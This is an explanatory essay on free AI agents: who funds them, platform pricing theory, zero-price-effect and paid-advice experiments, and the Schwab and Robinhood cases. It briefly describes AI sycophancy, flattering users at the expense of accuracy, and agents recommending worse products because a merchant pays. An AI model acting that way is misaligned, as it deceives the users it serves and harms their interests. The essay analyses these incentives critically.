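# Free AI agents: how a price of zero affects user scrutiny, consent and what providers optimize for

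## What a free AI agent is and who pays for it

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, such as searching, buying or writing code, rather than only answering questions. A free AI agent is one whose user pays no money for it. Running it still costs money, because every answer and every step of a task takes time on expensive computers. So either someone else pays, or the user gives up attention or personal data, or gets worse advice than they otherwise would.

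Most people who use AI don't pay for it. In December 2026 the Chinese news site DoNews, citing Bloomberg, reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* that OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million paid. That means roughly eleven in twelve used it for free.

Offering free agents on this scale raises three questions. Do people check a free agent less than one they pay for? How meaningful is their consent to its terms? And what does the provider optimize for when its income comes from someone other than the user?

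The first question is about scrutiny, the effort a user puts into checking a service's terms, motives and output. One reason to expect less scrutiny of a free service is the zero-price effect, in which demand rises more when a price falls to zero than the saving alone explains. The second question is about consent, which here means agreement that is informed and that the person could refuse without undue loss, so clicking "I accept" is not consent if either condition is unmet.

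The third is about incentives. Companies often make decisions using engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product, such as the share who return each day. A model trained to please its users can develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their own interest. The provider has a conflict of interest whenever it gains from the agent giving the user worse advice. The clearest example is a sponsored item, a product or link that appears, or gets favorable treatment, because someone paid for it. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling the user that the item is paid for and by whom.

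### Five sources of money

Advertising is the most familiar source of funding. Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click, so the provider earns more when people come back often, talk about things they might buy, and click on ads. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, surveyed the main assistants in May 2026 and found ads in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and around Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. A user can gain from an ad for something they need. The provider's interests conflict with the user's when the most useful answer produces no click, as when a repair tip would save the user from buying a new appliance.

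Developers have some control over whose interest an answer serves. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) assembled 58,999 answers with ads written into them and scored each one separately for its value to the user (relevance, coherence) and to the advertiser (ad effectiveness, likelihood of a click). Given suitable examples, models could raise or lower either value independently of the other. Further training on the best answers improved both. A provider that runs ads can therefore still choose how its model behaves, but advertising changes how much each choice earns.

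Merchant commissions work differently, because the merchant pays only when a sale goes through. The provider earns a commission only if the user buys from a participating merchant, and a percentage commission earns it more when the user buys something more expensive. Advising the user to wait, or to buy secondhand from a neighbor, earns it nothing. Checkout tools for such sales already exist, and Qiu and Mei list OpenAI's Instant Checkout, Microsoft's Copilot Checkout and Perplexity's Instant Buy. A provider can offer checkout without selling placement in its listings, and Perplexity states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.

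User data is a third source. A provider can use conversations to improve its models or to target ads to the same person elsewhere. According to Qiu and Mei, Meta says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalize content and ads across its platforms. A chat without ads can therefore still bring in advertising money. When a provider uses data this way, it gains from long, personal conversations, so asking one more question about the user's circumstances may make an agent both more helpful and more profitable.

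Investors can also cover the cost for a time. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. Investors gain from growth rather than from which product the agent recommends, so they benefit from whatever behavior attracts users and keeps them until the company finds another way to charge. Amazon and Nvidia also gain because they sell computing to AI companies.

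The last source of funding is paying customers. Subscribers and businesses pay more than their own use costs, and the surplus funds free use. Because the provider gains when a free user upgrades, it has a reason to make the free agent impressive but frustratingly limited. The share of users who pay seems to be growing. It was about 5% of weekly users in July 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), and about 8% on the December 2026 figures, though the later count may include business accounts that the earlier one left out.

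Most large providers combine several of these. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists advertising, subscriptions, e-commerce and metered access for developers as parts of OpenAI's revenue strategy.

### How a platform sets two prices

Economists use the theory of two-sided platforms to explain why one group pays and another does not. A two-sided platform is a business that serves two groups, such as users and advertisers, and sets a price for each. Rochet and Tirole (2003) pointed out in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* that these businesses often make their money on one side and treat the other as a loss leader. Newspapers and free television make their money from advertisers. Console makers sell to gamers cheaply and collect royalties from game developers, while makers of computer operating systems do the reverse and make their money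 from consumers.

*Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a market as two-sided if moving part of the charge from one side to the other, while holding the total constant, changes the volume of business. Serving two groups is not enough, since every shop deals with suppliers and buyers. Shifting a sales tax between merchant and customer doesn't change the volume, because they adjust the selling price to offset the shift. Users and advertisers have no selling price between them to adjust, so charging users a dollar more drives users away even if advertisers pay a dollar less.

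The 2003 model has the platform charge for each interaction. Suppose an interaction costs the platform five cents and the advertiser pays four. Serving the user then effectively costs one cent, and the platform adds its markup to that one cent. The economist Mark Armstrong's model, published in 2006, has the platform charge for joining instead, which is closer to a monthly account with an AI agent. Rochet and Tirole showed that both lead to the same kind of rule. For an account, in simplified form, it is:

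user's price = cost per user − what the user is worth to the other side + markup

The middle term is what the platform can collect from advertisers because this person has joined. The markup reflects market power. It equals the number of users divided by the number who would leave if the price rose by a dollar, so it is small when people leave easily. Later models keep this structure. In *Platform Competition and Interoperability*, Ekmekci, White and Wu (2025) write that the pricing formulas in this literature share three components: marginal cost, market power and a network discount.

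If an assistant costs its provider $2 a month per user, each user is worth $3 a month to advertisers, and the markup is $0.50, the formula gives a price of 2 − 3 + 0.50, or minus $0.50. This means the company would do best by paying each user fifty cents a month.

Companies rarely pay people to join, because the payment attracts people who want only the money. Choi and Jeon (2019), in *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints*, quote a remark by Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini that people could take computers at a negative price "and use them for landfill". With online accounts, someone could write a script that signs up ten thousand fake users who will never buy what an advertiser sells. Prices therefore usually stop at zero, and the exceptions tend to be payments that are hard to collect without doing something valuable. Rochet and Tirole count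 cash-back cards as a negative price, for example, but the customer has to buy something to get the cash back. A shopping agent that earns its money from commissions could pay rebates in the same way.

At a price of zero, the company in the example keeps $1 per user, though it would rather keep fifty cents and have more users. It can still spend the other fifty cents on attracting them, through a better model, higher usage limits or extra features. It can also bundle products. Choi and Jeon show how a company with a monopoly in one product can get around the zero-price floor by tying a second, ad-funded product to the first, so that the buyer receives the subsidy as a better deal on the bundle. Their examples include Google's requirement that phone makers who wanted its app store also install its search app.

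Now suppose the cost is $20 a month, a figure chosen to represent heavy use of an agent that works for hours on its own. Advertisers still value the user at $3, so the formula gives 20 − 3 + 0.50, or $17.50. Advertising that more than pays for search or light chat covers only a small part of this cost. To reach zero, the user would have to be worth $20.50 a month to somebody. At a commission of, say, 5%, the user would have to buy $350 of goods through the agent every month in addition to seeing the ads. The fact that search can be free therefore doesn't mean that agents can be, a problem that Amp Free, a coding agent with ads, had to face.

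The available figures are rough, but they suggest that $3 a month is a high estimate for now. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than 1 billion weekly users. That is about $1 per user per year, or eight cents a month. The amount per person who sees ads is higher, since subscribers on the more expensive plans see none and ad sales were only just starting in several regions. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites an estimate of more than $9 billion for OpenAI's computing in 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. That is nearly a dollar per user per month, though it overstates the cost of a free user because it includes computing for paid services. Even so, advertising in its first months probably covered only part of what free users cost, and subscribers and investors paid the rest.

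Subscriptions could not cover the cost of heavy agent use by every free user. With eleven free users for each subscriber, a monthly cost of $1 per free user means each subscriber must bring in an extra $11. A cost of $20 means an extra $220, and the basic ChatGPT subscription that Reuters described was $20. Agents do appear to use far more computing power than chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* reported OpenAI's statement that work through Codex, its coding agent, made up 99.8% of weekly output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) "across the company". That phrase may refer to OpenAI's own staff rather than its customers, and tokens do not convert neatly into dollars, so the figure supports the claim that agents cost more than chat but does not establish a cost of $20 per free user.

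### The price and the funding model

It is easy to treat "free" and "paid for by advertisers" as the same thing. The market already contains all four combinations.

| | No ads in the service | Ads in the service |
|---|---|---|
| User pays nothing | Claude's free version | ChatGPT Free |
| User pays | ChatGPT Plus | ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid plan |

Price affects how users behave, and the funding model affects how the provider behaves. If people examine a product less because it is free, they should do so with Claude's free version as much as with ChatGPT's. The provider has an advertising incentive even with ChatGPT Go subscribers, who pay. Comparing ChatGPT Free with ChatGPT Plus cannot separate the two effects, because the plans differ in both price and funding model.

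Choi and Jeon (2022), in *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets*, modeled a monopoly that earns money from advertisers and must choose between designs that favor users and designs that favor advertisers. When the company could set any price for users, even a negative one, its design favored users more than the design that would maximize the total benefit to users, advertisers and the company. If it captured the whole value of the advertising, its design had no bias toward either side. With the price stuck at zero, its design favored advertisers too much, and it collected too much personal data.

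The $2 assistant shows why. Suppose it has 100 users at a price of zero and earns $1 on each, and the company considers collecting more data. Each user would lose privacy worth ten cents, and the company would earn 28 cents more per user from advertisers. With a markup of fifty cents, users are sensitive enough that about a fifth would leave. The company would then earn $1.28 on each of the remaining 80 users, or $102.40 instead of $100, so it goes ahead. Users lose about $9 in total. If the company could change the price, it could compensate every user with ten cents, keep all 100 and still earn more. With the price fixed at zero, it can't compensate them, and its profit doesn't reflect the loss to those who stay.

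Choi and Jeon find that a company charging a fixed price above zero still favors advertisers if it keeps a large enough share of the advertising value. The threshold depends on how sensitive users are to price. If a 1% price increase loses 1% of users, the threshold is one half. Paid plans with ads fall within this case.

Competition can reverse the result. When rivals are close substitutes, users leave a platform whose design annoys them, and Choi and Jeon find that strong enough competition leads even a zero-price platform to favor its users. They point to Facebook, which promised privacy while it was challenging MySpace and weakened its privacy protections once its serious competitors had gone. Providers of AI assistants now compete hard, so their restraint with advertising is weak evidence of how they will behave if one or two come to dominate.

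The model also assumes that users know how much they lose from a design. In the example, only the prospect of losing a fifth of its users restrains the company, and users leave over a loss they have noticed. If 5 of the 100 notice, only about one leaves. The company's earnings rise to $126.72, and the 95 who didn't notice still bear the loss.

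## The chocolate experiment: how people judge free offers

Choi and Jeon assume in their model that users know what they give up when they use a free service. Whether users do know depends partly on how carefully people judge anything that is free. The best-known evidence on this comes from experiments with chocolate.

### A Kiss or a truffle

*How Small is Zero Price?* (Shampan'er and Ariely, 2006) describes a stand the two researchers set up in the student center of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The stand offered a Hershey's Kiss, a small, cheap chocolate, and a more expensive Lindt truffle. A sign limited each person to one chocolate. At some times the Kiss cost 1 cent and the truffle 15 cents. At other times both cost a cent less, so the Kiss was free and the truffle cost 14 cents. The price signs lay flat on the table, where people could read them only from close up,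 and the researchers counted anyone who looked and walked on as taking nothing. The experiment had 398 participants, some of whom saw a third pair of prices. Researchers usually cite the later version of the paper, which Shampan'er and Ariely published with Nina Mazar in 2007.

Among those who took a chocolate at the higher prices, 73% chose the truffle and 27% the Kiss. After both prices fell by a cent, 31% chose the truffle and 69% the Kiss.

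Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning doesn't predict this reversal. It assumes that people pick the option whose value to them exceeds its price by the most. Suppose someone values a truffle at 30 cents and a Kiss at 10. At the higher prices, the truffle is worth 15 cents more to them than it costs, and the Kiss 9 cents more. At the lower prices, the differences are 16 and 10 cents. The truffle leads by 6 cents both times because both prices fell by the same amount.

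Lower prices can still bring in new customers. Someone who values a Kiss at half a cent would leave it at 1 cent but take it for free. With enough such people, the Kiss's share would grow without anyone switching from truffles, so the percentages above don't rule out cost-benefit reasoning. Truffle sales do, because under that reasoning they should rise or stay the same when both chocolates get cheaper by the same amount. At the stand, they fell from 36% of everyone who looked at the prices to 19%.

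Shampan'er and Ariely propose that a product gains extra value in people's minds when it becomes free. If that bonus is 8 cents, the person in the example feels 18 cents ahead with the free Kiss and 16 cents ahead with the truffle, so they switch to the Kiss. People switch when the bonus is larger than the truffle's advantage without it, so those who strongly prefer truffles keep buying them.

The effect seems to come from a price of zero, not from low prices in general. In a survey, 60 people made a hypothetical choice between a Kiss and a Ferrero Rocher, another premium chocolate. When the Kiss dropped from 2 cents to 1 and the Ferrero from 27 cents to 26, the Ferrero's share stayed at 40%. When both prices dropped by another cent, making the Kiss free, the Ferrero's share fell to 10%.

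People might also choose the free Kiss because it saves them the trouble of finding a coin. To test this, the researchers moved to an MIT cafeteria, where the cashier added the price of any chocolate to a bill the customer was already paying. The reversal was just as large, and it also appeared with other goods.

| Choice | Prices when both cost something | Share choosing the cheaper item | Prices when the cheaper item is free | Share choosing the cheaper item |
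|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss or truffle, student center | 1¢ and 15¢ | 27% | 0 and 14¢ | 69% |
| Kiss or truffle, cafeteria | 1¢ and 14¢ | 21% | 0 and 13¢ | 71% |
| Small or large Snickers bar, priced in Kisses | 1 and 2 Kisses | 7% | 0 and 1 Kiss | 70% |
| $10 or $20 Amazon gift certificate | $1 and $8 | 36% | 0 and $7 | 100% |
| Small or large television (imaginary) | $99 and $698 | 43% | 0 and about $600 | 83% |

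The first two rows leave out people who took neither chocolate. The television survey suggests that the effect isn't limited to trivial purchases, but nobody in it spent any money. Shampan'er and Ariely doubt that the effect would work the same way for very large purchases. They suggest that a price of $100 for a car might feel like zero too.

### Three explanations

Shampan'er and Ariely considered three reasons why a price of zero might be special. One is social norms, since people may treat a free chocolate as a gift and value it more. To test this, the researchers offered some people a Kiss together with a penny, in effect a price of minus one cent. Money changing hands makes the offer a transaction, so the appeal should have faded if it came from gift-giving, but it didn't. In this experiment of 342 people, 38% chose the truffle when it cost 14 cents and the Kiss cost 1 cent. Only 16%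 chose the truffle when the Kiss was free, and the share was the same when the Kiss came with a penny.

Another possible explanation is that people find it hard to compare values. Most can't say what a chocolate is worth to them in cents. A free one is certain to leave them better off, while a truffle at 13 cents might not. If this were the cause, the effect should shrink when the price and the product are the same kind of thing. On Halloween, one of the researchers gave 34 trick-or-treating children three Kisses each and let them trade Kisses for Snickers bars. Nearly all of them bought the large bar when it cost two Kisses and the small one cost one, but most took the small bar when it was free and the large one cost one Kiss.

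The choice between gift certificates shows the same effect, and the mistake is easy to measure because both options have a dollar value. Buying a $20 certificate for $7 leaves a person $13 ahead, while taking a free $10 certificate leaves them $10 ahead. Everyone who faced this choice took the free certificate and so gave up $3.

The remaining explanation is that an offer with no price feels good because it has no obvious downside, and people use that feeling as a shortcut for deciding. The researchers asked 243 people to rate one offer each by circling one of five faces, from unhappy to very happy. The free Kiss averaged 4.1. A Kiss for 1 cent, a truffle for 13 cents and a truffle for 14 cents all averaged between 2.8 and 3.0. Taking one cent off the price raised the Kiss's rating by more than a point but barely changed the truffle's.

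This shows that free offers feel better, but not that people choose them because of that feeling. To test whether they do, the researchers tried to get people to rely on something else.

### What happened when people had to think

Two hundred students imagined choosing between a Kiss and a truffle at a supermarket checkout. Half chose straight away. The other half first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much more they liked truffles than Kisses and how much more they would hate paying the truffle's price than the Kiss's.

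Making the Kiss free raised its share from 29% to 64% among students who chose straight away, but only from 33% to 40% among those who answered the questions first, a change small enough to be due to chance. Choices barely differed across the four groups, except among students who saw a free Kiss and answered no questions.

This result matters more than the reversal for the question of whether people scrutinize free services less. The students were able to compare the two offers, and two short questions were enough to make them do it. A price of zero seems to have led people to skip a comparison that they otherwise made without prompting. If the same happens with AI, many users of a free agent may be able to judge its terms but not do so.

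The experiment was small, with about 50 students in each group and no real purchases. The difference between the two halves was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.03 for the Kiss and 0.02 for the truffle). The questions also made the comparison much easier, because they named the only two things that mattered, taste and price. Someone choosing a free AI agent would need to ask how the provider earns its money and what it does with their conversations, and they might not know the answers. The students also made only one choice between two offers, whereas an agent's work needs checking with every answer after the user has signed up.

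### Tests by other researchers

All of these results come from one research group, so independent tests matter a lot, and their results are mixed. *The Role of Social Norms in Zero Price effects* (Zhang, Lane and Grisolia, 2023) reviews later studies in which a price of zero made no significant difference to demand, and others in which it reduced demand.

One reason is that the chocolate stand allowed only one item per person. Ariely also ran an experiment with Uri Gneezy and Ernan Haruvy in which students could take more than one candy. *The Psychology of Free* (Caceres-Santamaria, 2025) reports that students took an average of 3.45 pieces at one cent each and 1.09 when the candy was free. At those rates, a free offer has to attract more than three times as many people as the one-cent offer to increase the total amount of candy taken. The usual explanation is that taking a handful of free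 candy looks greedy, while buying a handful doesn't.

Zhang, Lane and Grisolia tested this idea. They first asked people how socially appropriate it was to take various amounts, and found that approval fell faster with quantity when an item was free than when it cost one cent. They then offered real goods to the public. Because a free item also saves the effort of paying, they ran the free condition in two ways, either handing the goods out or having people pay and immediately refunding them. The results differed markedly, which suggests that convenience matters more than the cafeteria experiment implied, or that the refund made people suspicious. In many cases a price of zero drew in more people, and it almost always reduced the amount each person took.

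This supports part of the original finding, that "free" attracts people. It doesn't test the reversal, because people weren't choosing between a cheap product and a better one. It's also unclear whether manners would limit use of an online service, where nobody is watching and one person's use doesn't visibly leave less for others.

### Free services online

The effect could be weaker for online services than for chocolate, because users often give up something other than money, such as attention or personal data. People also tend to expect internet services to be free, so they may not feel lucky to get one.

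*How consumers assess free e-services* (Hüttel, Schumann and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the effect holds despite these differences. An earlier version is a chapter of Hüttel's dissertation, *Three Essays on Success Factors of Digital and Non-digital Services* (2017). The researchers invented a video streaming service called Netstream, with a basic and a premium version. Some participants could get the basic version for free, while others would have to pay for either version.

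The zero-price effect appeared here too, across four experiments. Like Shampan'er and Ariely, Hüttel attributes it to positive feeling, but finds that the feeling changes two separate judgments. People rated the benefits of a free service higher and its non-monetary costs, such as interruptions from advertising, lower. Earlier research on risk similarly found that when people like an activity, they tend to think it both more beneficial and less dangerous, even though benefit and danger often go together.

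Hüttel concludes that people were aware of the advertising but judged it to be less of a burden when the service was free, which would explain the lower cost ratings. To test whether people were so pleased with a free service that they failed to notice the ads, participants in one of the experiments were asked to estimate how long the advertising would last and how many breaks there would be in an hour.

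Disclosure alone may not fix the problem, because telling users that a service carries ads gives them a fact these participants already had. The chocolate questions worked by making people weigh one thing against another. A notice that prompts a comparison, for example by showing the price of the same service without ads, might therefore do more than a notice that ads exist. Neither set of experiments tested such a notice.

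Hüttel also found that reciprocity, the sense that one owes something in return for a gift, made people more willing to accept advertising in a free service. In the dissertation, Hüttel advises companies to use this when they justify their ads, so a message such as "ads keep this service free" may both inform users and make them more tolerant.

The streaming results apply only partly to AI agents, because the Netstream experiments tested only a drawback that people can see. A viewer notices an ad break and knows roughly how much time it takes. When an agent recommends a slightly worse product because a merchant pays commission, the user sees only the recommendation. Users may therefore miss this drawback altogether, rather than just giving it too little weight as viewers may do with ads.

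### Paying for advice

The studies so far concern what people choose, but research on how people treat advice once they have it suggests the opposite effect.

Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked 73 students to estimate the dates of events in US history, such as the Cuban missile crisis. The students then answered the same questions again, with the option of seeing another student's estimate for each one. This advice was free in one round and cost $4 for a set of 15 questions in another. Students earned 40 cents for every answer within ten years of the right date, and they knew the advice came from randomly chosen students who were no more expert than they were.

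Gino measured how far each student moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a student first guesses 1970, sees advice of 1960 and settles on 1965. The student moved 5 of the 10 years toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

Students gave free advice an average weight of 0.46 and paid advice 0.72. Since the advisers knew as much as the students on average, the students would have been most accurate if they had weighted the advice and their own judgment equally, at 0.5 each. They used free advice about right but relied much too heavily on paid advice.

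People who buy advice may be the ones who need it most, so Gino checked for this in several ways. The 41 students who bought advice had also received free advice in their other round, and they gave the free advice a weight of only about 0.4. In a second experiment, 88 people received advice whether they wanted it or not, and Gino charged them for it in one round. They gave free advice a weight of 0.42 and paid advice a weight of 0.62.

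The third experiment has the best design for separating the effect of paying from the kind of person who pays. Gino offered advice to 168 people and told them that a coin toss would decide whether they paid for it. The possible price was $1 for half of them and $2 for the other half. Eighty people accepted the offer.

| Possible price | Weight given by those who got it free | Weight given by those who paid |
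|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| $2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Gino attributes the pattern to sunk costs: the more people have spent on something, the more they want to get some use out of it. Participants' use of the advice had almost no relation to how accurate they thought it was, which counts against the idea that they took a higher price as a sign of quality. The results for free advice fit the sunk-cost explanation less well. People who won the coin toss paid nothing in either case, yet those who had risked $2 used the advice somewhat more. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), or people willing to risk $2 may have been more inclined to use advice to begin with.

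The table also shows no special jump at zero. Going from free to $1 added 0.13 to the weight, and going from $1 to $2 added 0.14. So this looks like an effect of how much people pay rather than the zero-price effect, in which cutting the price from one cent to zero matters far more than cutting it from two cents to one.

If Gino's results hold for AI, paying subscribers would give an assistant's answers more weight than free users would, and so be at greater risk of trusting it too much. But there would be many more free users. In the first experiment, 95% of students accepted advice when it was free and 56% when it cost $4. Averaged over everyone who got the offer, including those who declined, free advice had a weight of about 0.43 and paid advice about 0.40, so making advice free spread roughly the same total influence over more people.

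However, the weight participants gave advice doesn't show how closely they examined it. Someone who moved only a little toward the advice may have considered it carefully and found it doubtful, or may have barely read it. Participants couldn't look anything up, and nobody told them which answers were right until the end. A subscription is also less closely tied to any single answer than a $4 fee for 15 estimates, so subscribers might use the assistant more often to get their money's worth, without changing how much they trust each reply.

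There is little independent confirmation of these results. Gino cites two earlier experiments by other teams in which people who paid in advance used advice more, but the advisers there were experts, so participants had good reason to think the advice valuable. *Living #136* is a page from Many Co-Authors, a project that documents where the data in published studies came from. The page has space for authors to discuss retractions and replication attempts, and Gino has written nothing there about this paper. It would be unwise to rely heavily on these numbers until another group has repeated the work.

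### When free looks suspicious

A price of zero can also make people wary. At the MIT stand, 39% of those who looked at the prices walked away from a free chocolate. Some may have been in a hurry or disliked chocolate, and Shampan'er and Ariely suspect they counted some passers-by who never noticed the offer.

*The Zero Price Effect(s)*, a seminar abstract from the University of Groningen describing joint work with Monika Leszczynska and Vicki Morwitz, proposes another reason. It reports that although "free" increases demand, it also makes an offer seem less trustworthy, so some people turn down an opportunity that would have been good for them. The abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large this effect is.

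Dallas and Morwitz (2018), in *There Ain’t No Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, studied "pseudo-free" offers, which companies present as free but which require something other than money, such as filling in a survey or handing over personal information. Most free AI services fit that description. People generally responded well to such offers because they assumed the company had neutral or good reasons for making them, and so saw the exchange as fair. Their preference for these offers weakened when something about the offer or its setting suggested a bad motive.

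So suspicion appears to depend on whether people have a reason to think about motives. A familiar app from a well-known company gives them little reason to. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, which suggests that distrust of free offers isn't keeping many away. Suspicion may even leave a free service with users who are less watchful as a group, because the most distrustful people never sign up. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by comparing people who accept a free offer with those who refuse.

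Initial suspicion also doesn't necessarily lead to checking later. A person might hesitate over a free agent, decide it is probably fine, and stop thinking about it.

### Evidence on AI itself

No published experiment appears to vary the price of an AI assistant and measure how much people rely on it or how often they check its answers. The claim that people scrutinize free AI less is therefore an analogy from studies of chocolate, streaming video and history quizzes.

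The analogy between chocolates and AI plans is weakest on price. The chocolate experiments isolated the effect of zero by changing both prices by one cent. ChatGPT's basic subscription has cost $20 a month more than its free version, and a saving of that size can explain most people's choice without any special attraction to zero. A test for a zero-price effect would have to compare, say, how people choose between plans at $1 and $21 with how they choose between plans at $0 and $20. Many users also never choose between plans, because they start with the free version by default. For those who use it daily, the pleasure of getting something for nothing may wear off after a year.

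Comparing today's free and paying users wouldn't answer the question either, because people who pay probably use AI more and for different work, and may know more about its mistakes.

A good test could borrow Gino's coin toss. Participants would all agree to use the same assistant, knowing that chance would decide whether they paid nothing, $1 or $2. Some of its answers would contain planted errors, and some of its recommendations would favor a worse product. The researchers would count how often people opened a source, asked a follow-up question or caught an error. If zero has a special effect on scrutiny, checking should rise sharply between $0 and $1 and much less between $1 and $2. If Gino's result applies here, people who paid more would follow the bad recommendations more often.

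## Zero-fee investing: automated advice paid for indirectly

Nobody has measured what users give up when they use a free AI agent, but US regulators have come close to measuring this for free investment services. Charles Schwab and Robinhood both offered free automated services by 2015, and both later faced regulatory action over how they made their money.

### Schwab's cash

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is a robo-adviser, a program that asks a client roughly a dozen questions, picks a mix of investments, and buys and sells for the client. It follows much simpler rules than an AI agent but, like an agent, it acts without asking permission each time.

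Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser but kept part of every portfolio in cash. Between March 2015 and November 2018, the cash share ranged from 6% to 29.4%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

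In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three Schwab companies with misleading these clients. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab had told them that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash, and that the program would seek optimal returns. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, holding that cash would earn clients less money for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the cash share "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". The Schwab companies agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and $52 million in repaid profits and interest, without admitting or denying the findings.

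Suppose a client has $50,000 in such a portfolio, with 10% in cash, and the cash earns 4 percentage points less than the investments that would otherwise take its place. These rates are illustrative. The yearly cost is:

$50,000 × 10% × 4% = $200

That is equivalent to a 0.4% fee. Schwab lists the advisory fees of two rivals, Betterment and Wealthfront, as 0.25% in December 2025. With 10% in cash, the gap between the returns on cash and the other investments has to exceed 2.5 percentage points for the free service to cost more than theirs. Unlike a fee, this cost changes with the market. If the other investments fell by 10% while cash earned 3%, holding cash would save the client $650.

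The client can also lose more than Schwab gains. If the bank lends the $5,000 at 2 points more than it pays the client, it makes $100, while the client gives up $200. The client gets a safer portfolio in return for part of that $200, but the SEC's finding implies that the client gets nothing for the rest. Charging a $100 fee instead might have earned Schwab just as much and left the client better off. But Schwab could not then have advertised a zero fee, and the chocolate experiments suggest that people value "free" at more than the money it saves them.

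Schwab (2022) defended the arrangement in a statement on the settlement, calling cash a key part of any sound investment strategy and saying it was proud to let investors choose to pay no fee in return for holding some. It added that "we do not hide the fact that our firm generates revenue". This defense has some merit. Before the launch, *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee* (Shidler, 2015) reported from Schwab's regulatory filing that as much as 30% of clients' money would go to Schwab's bank. A client who read the trade press could therefore have known how Schwab made money, but no client could look up Schwab's internal finding about how the cash affected returns.

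Schwab now discloses more. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists the cash as a source of revenue, along with fees on Schwab's own funds and payments for directing trades, and gives sample portfolios with 6.9%, 10.5% and 15% in cash. The cash paid 3.21% from June 2026, a rate Schwab ties to the yield of one of its money market funds.

It is unclear whether the openness has changed how people see the price. *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review*, a 2026 page on a comparison site that may earn commissions on sign-ups, quotes Schwab's current brochure as saying the program "is not free of charge", yet lists "No fees, commissions, or service charges" as its first advantage. The page also gives results for a real Schwab account that a research firm tracks against a benchmark that includes a 0.30% fee. The account was 1.90% ahead over the year to March 2026, helped by a large holding of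 foreign stocks, but 0.77% behind over eight years. One account can't isolate the effect of the cash, but the eight-year result doesn't suggest that the free service was cheaper.

### Robinhood and payment for order flow

The stockbroker Robinhood charged no commission on share trades when rivals charged about $5 an order. It had 9 million approved accounts by June 2019. Its largest source of revenue was payment for order flow, the money trading firms pay a broker for sending them its customers' orders. The firms hope to profit by taking the other side of those trades.

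Trading firms can also compete for orders by giving the customer a slightly better price than the best one on public display, which brokers call price improvement. The same money funds both price improvement and payments to brokers, so more of one leaves less for the other. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), at least one trading firm told Robinhood that large brokers typically split this money 80/20 in their customers' favor. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse, explicitly offering to accept less price improvement for its customers in exchange for higher payments to itself.

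Suppose a trading firm is willing to give up $5 on a small order. A typical broker's customer gets $4 of it and a Robinhood customer gets $1. The Robinhood customer is $3 worse off on the price but saves a $5 commission, and so comes out $2 ahead. If the firm gives up $25 on a larger order, the customers get $20 and $5. The Robinhood customer then loses $15 on the price and ends up $10 behind, even after saving the commission. With these splits, the Robinhood customer is worse off overall once the firm gives up more than about $8.

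Robinhood's own analysis in March 2019 found that for most orders of more than 100 shares, customers would have done better at a broker that charged commission. Orders of more than 500 shares lost an average of over $15 in price improvement compared with competitors, and those of more than 2,000 shares lost over $23.

The SEC calculated that between October 2016 and June 2019 "certain Robinhood orders" lost about $34.1 million compared with what they would have received elsewhere, even after subtracting the commissions saved. Because the total covers only "certain" orders, it may leave out small ones that came out ahead. The loss averages less than $4 per account across 9 million accounts, but it fell mainly on people who placed large orders.

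From 2017, Robinhood's "smart order router" served customers' interests in a limited way. It sent each order to whichever trading firm had provided the most price improvement on that stock over the previous 30 days, but it chose only among firms that had agreed to Robinhood's payment rates. When one firm refused to keep paying those rates, Robinhood stopped sending it orders. An AI agent could have the same problem if it always picked the best hotel for the user from a list of only hotels that pay to be on it.

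Few customers seem to have asked how Robinhood made money. Its customer service received about 150 questions on the subject between 2015 and August 2018, a tiny number for a broker with millions of customers. This is some of the only direct evidence of how often users of a free service ask who pays for it. The count probably understates their curiosity, since Robinhood's home page linked to an answer for much of that time. There is also no count from a broker that charged commission to compare it with.

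Customers who did ask how Robinhood made money got a misleading answer. In December 2014, after a best-selling book made payment for order flow controversial, Robinhood removed it from the web page that explained its revenue. On a separate page it described this revenue as "negligible", though it made up more than 80% of the company's income from 2015 to mid-2016. In 2018 training documents, it told staff to "avoid" the subject. Robinhood did state in its customer agreement that it "may" receive such payments, and it put the legally required reports in a "Disclosure Library" on its website. Customers who clicked "I accept" had therefore agreed to terms that mentioned the payments, but they had hardly given informed consent.

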